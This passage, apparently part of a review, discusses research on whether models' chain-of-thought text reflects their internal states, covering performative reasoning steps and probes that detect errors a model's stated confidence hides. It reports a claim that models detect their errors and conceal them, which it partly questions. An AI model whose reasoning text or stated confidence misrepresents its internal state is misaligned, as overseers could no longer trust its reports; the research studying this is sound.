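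Some traces reflect genuine reasoning. Boppana and colleagues found that text in which a model backtracks or expresses a sudden realization occurred almost only in answers where the probe also registered a large shift. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) sorts mismatches between the text and the internal state into five types, including steps that are logically valid but come after the answer has formed. Three people who classified 100 of these mismatches agreed fairly well, at 0.71 on a scale similar to $\kappa$, but they had a summary of the model's internal trajectory, which an ordinary reader does not have.

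A model's internal activity can also contain signs of an error that its text lacks. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a simple probe to predict whether a maths trace would end in a wrong answer. They measured the probability that a random wrong trace gets a higher error score than a random correct one, so guessing would give 0.5. On a small Qwen model, the probe reached 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's own stated confidence. The model's average confidence rating was 4.55 out of 5 when it was wrong and 4.87 when it was right.

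After only the first step of a trace, the probe scored 0.79, and a classifier that read the text of that step scored 0.59. Yuan and colleagues infer that the model detects its errors and conceals them. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the probe may be measuring the problem's difficulty, since the internal state at the first step also reflects the problem, which the text classifier never saw. The researchers did compare right and wrong traces for the same problem, and the wrong ones generally got higher error scores. But this difference disappeared with a model trained to reason, on a sample of only 14 problems.

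The signal was little help in correcting the models' errors. Adjusting the internal state to remove it barely helped, and telling the models to try again made them three points less accurate. Even when the researchers asked for retries only on answers they knew were wrong, accuracy rose by just one point. Asking a model to check its work is therefore a poor substitute for giving it the missing fact.

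The probe also can't separate a recall failure from a bad inference, because the researchers trained it only on whether the final answer was wrong. Jeong and colleagues came closer. They found that a probe of a model's internal activity could tell passages of recall from passages of deduction better than a classifier that used only the words. But their probe identifies whether a passage is recall or deduction, not whether it is correct, and the distinction weakened when the passages contained factual errors. A more useful probe would need training traces with known causes of error, which the five checks could supply.
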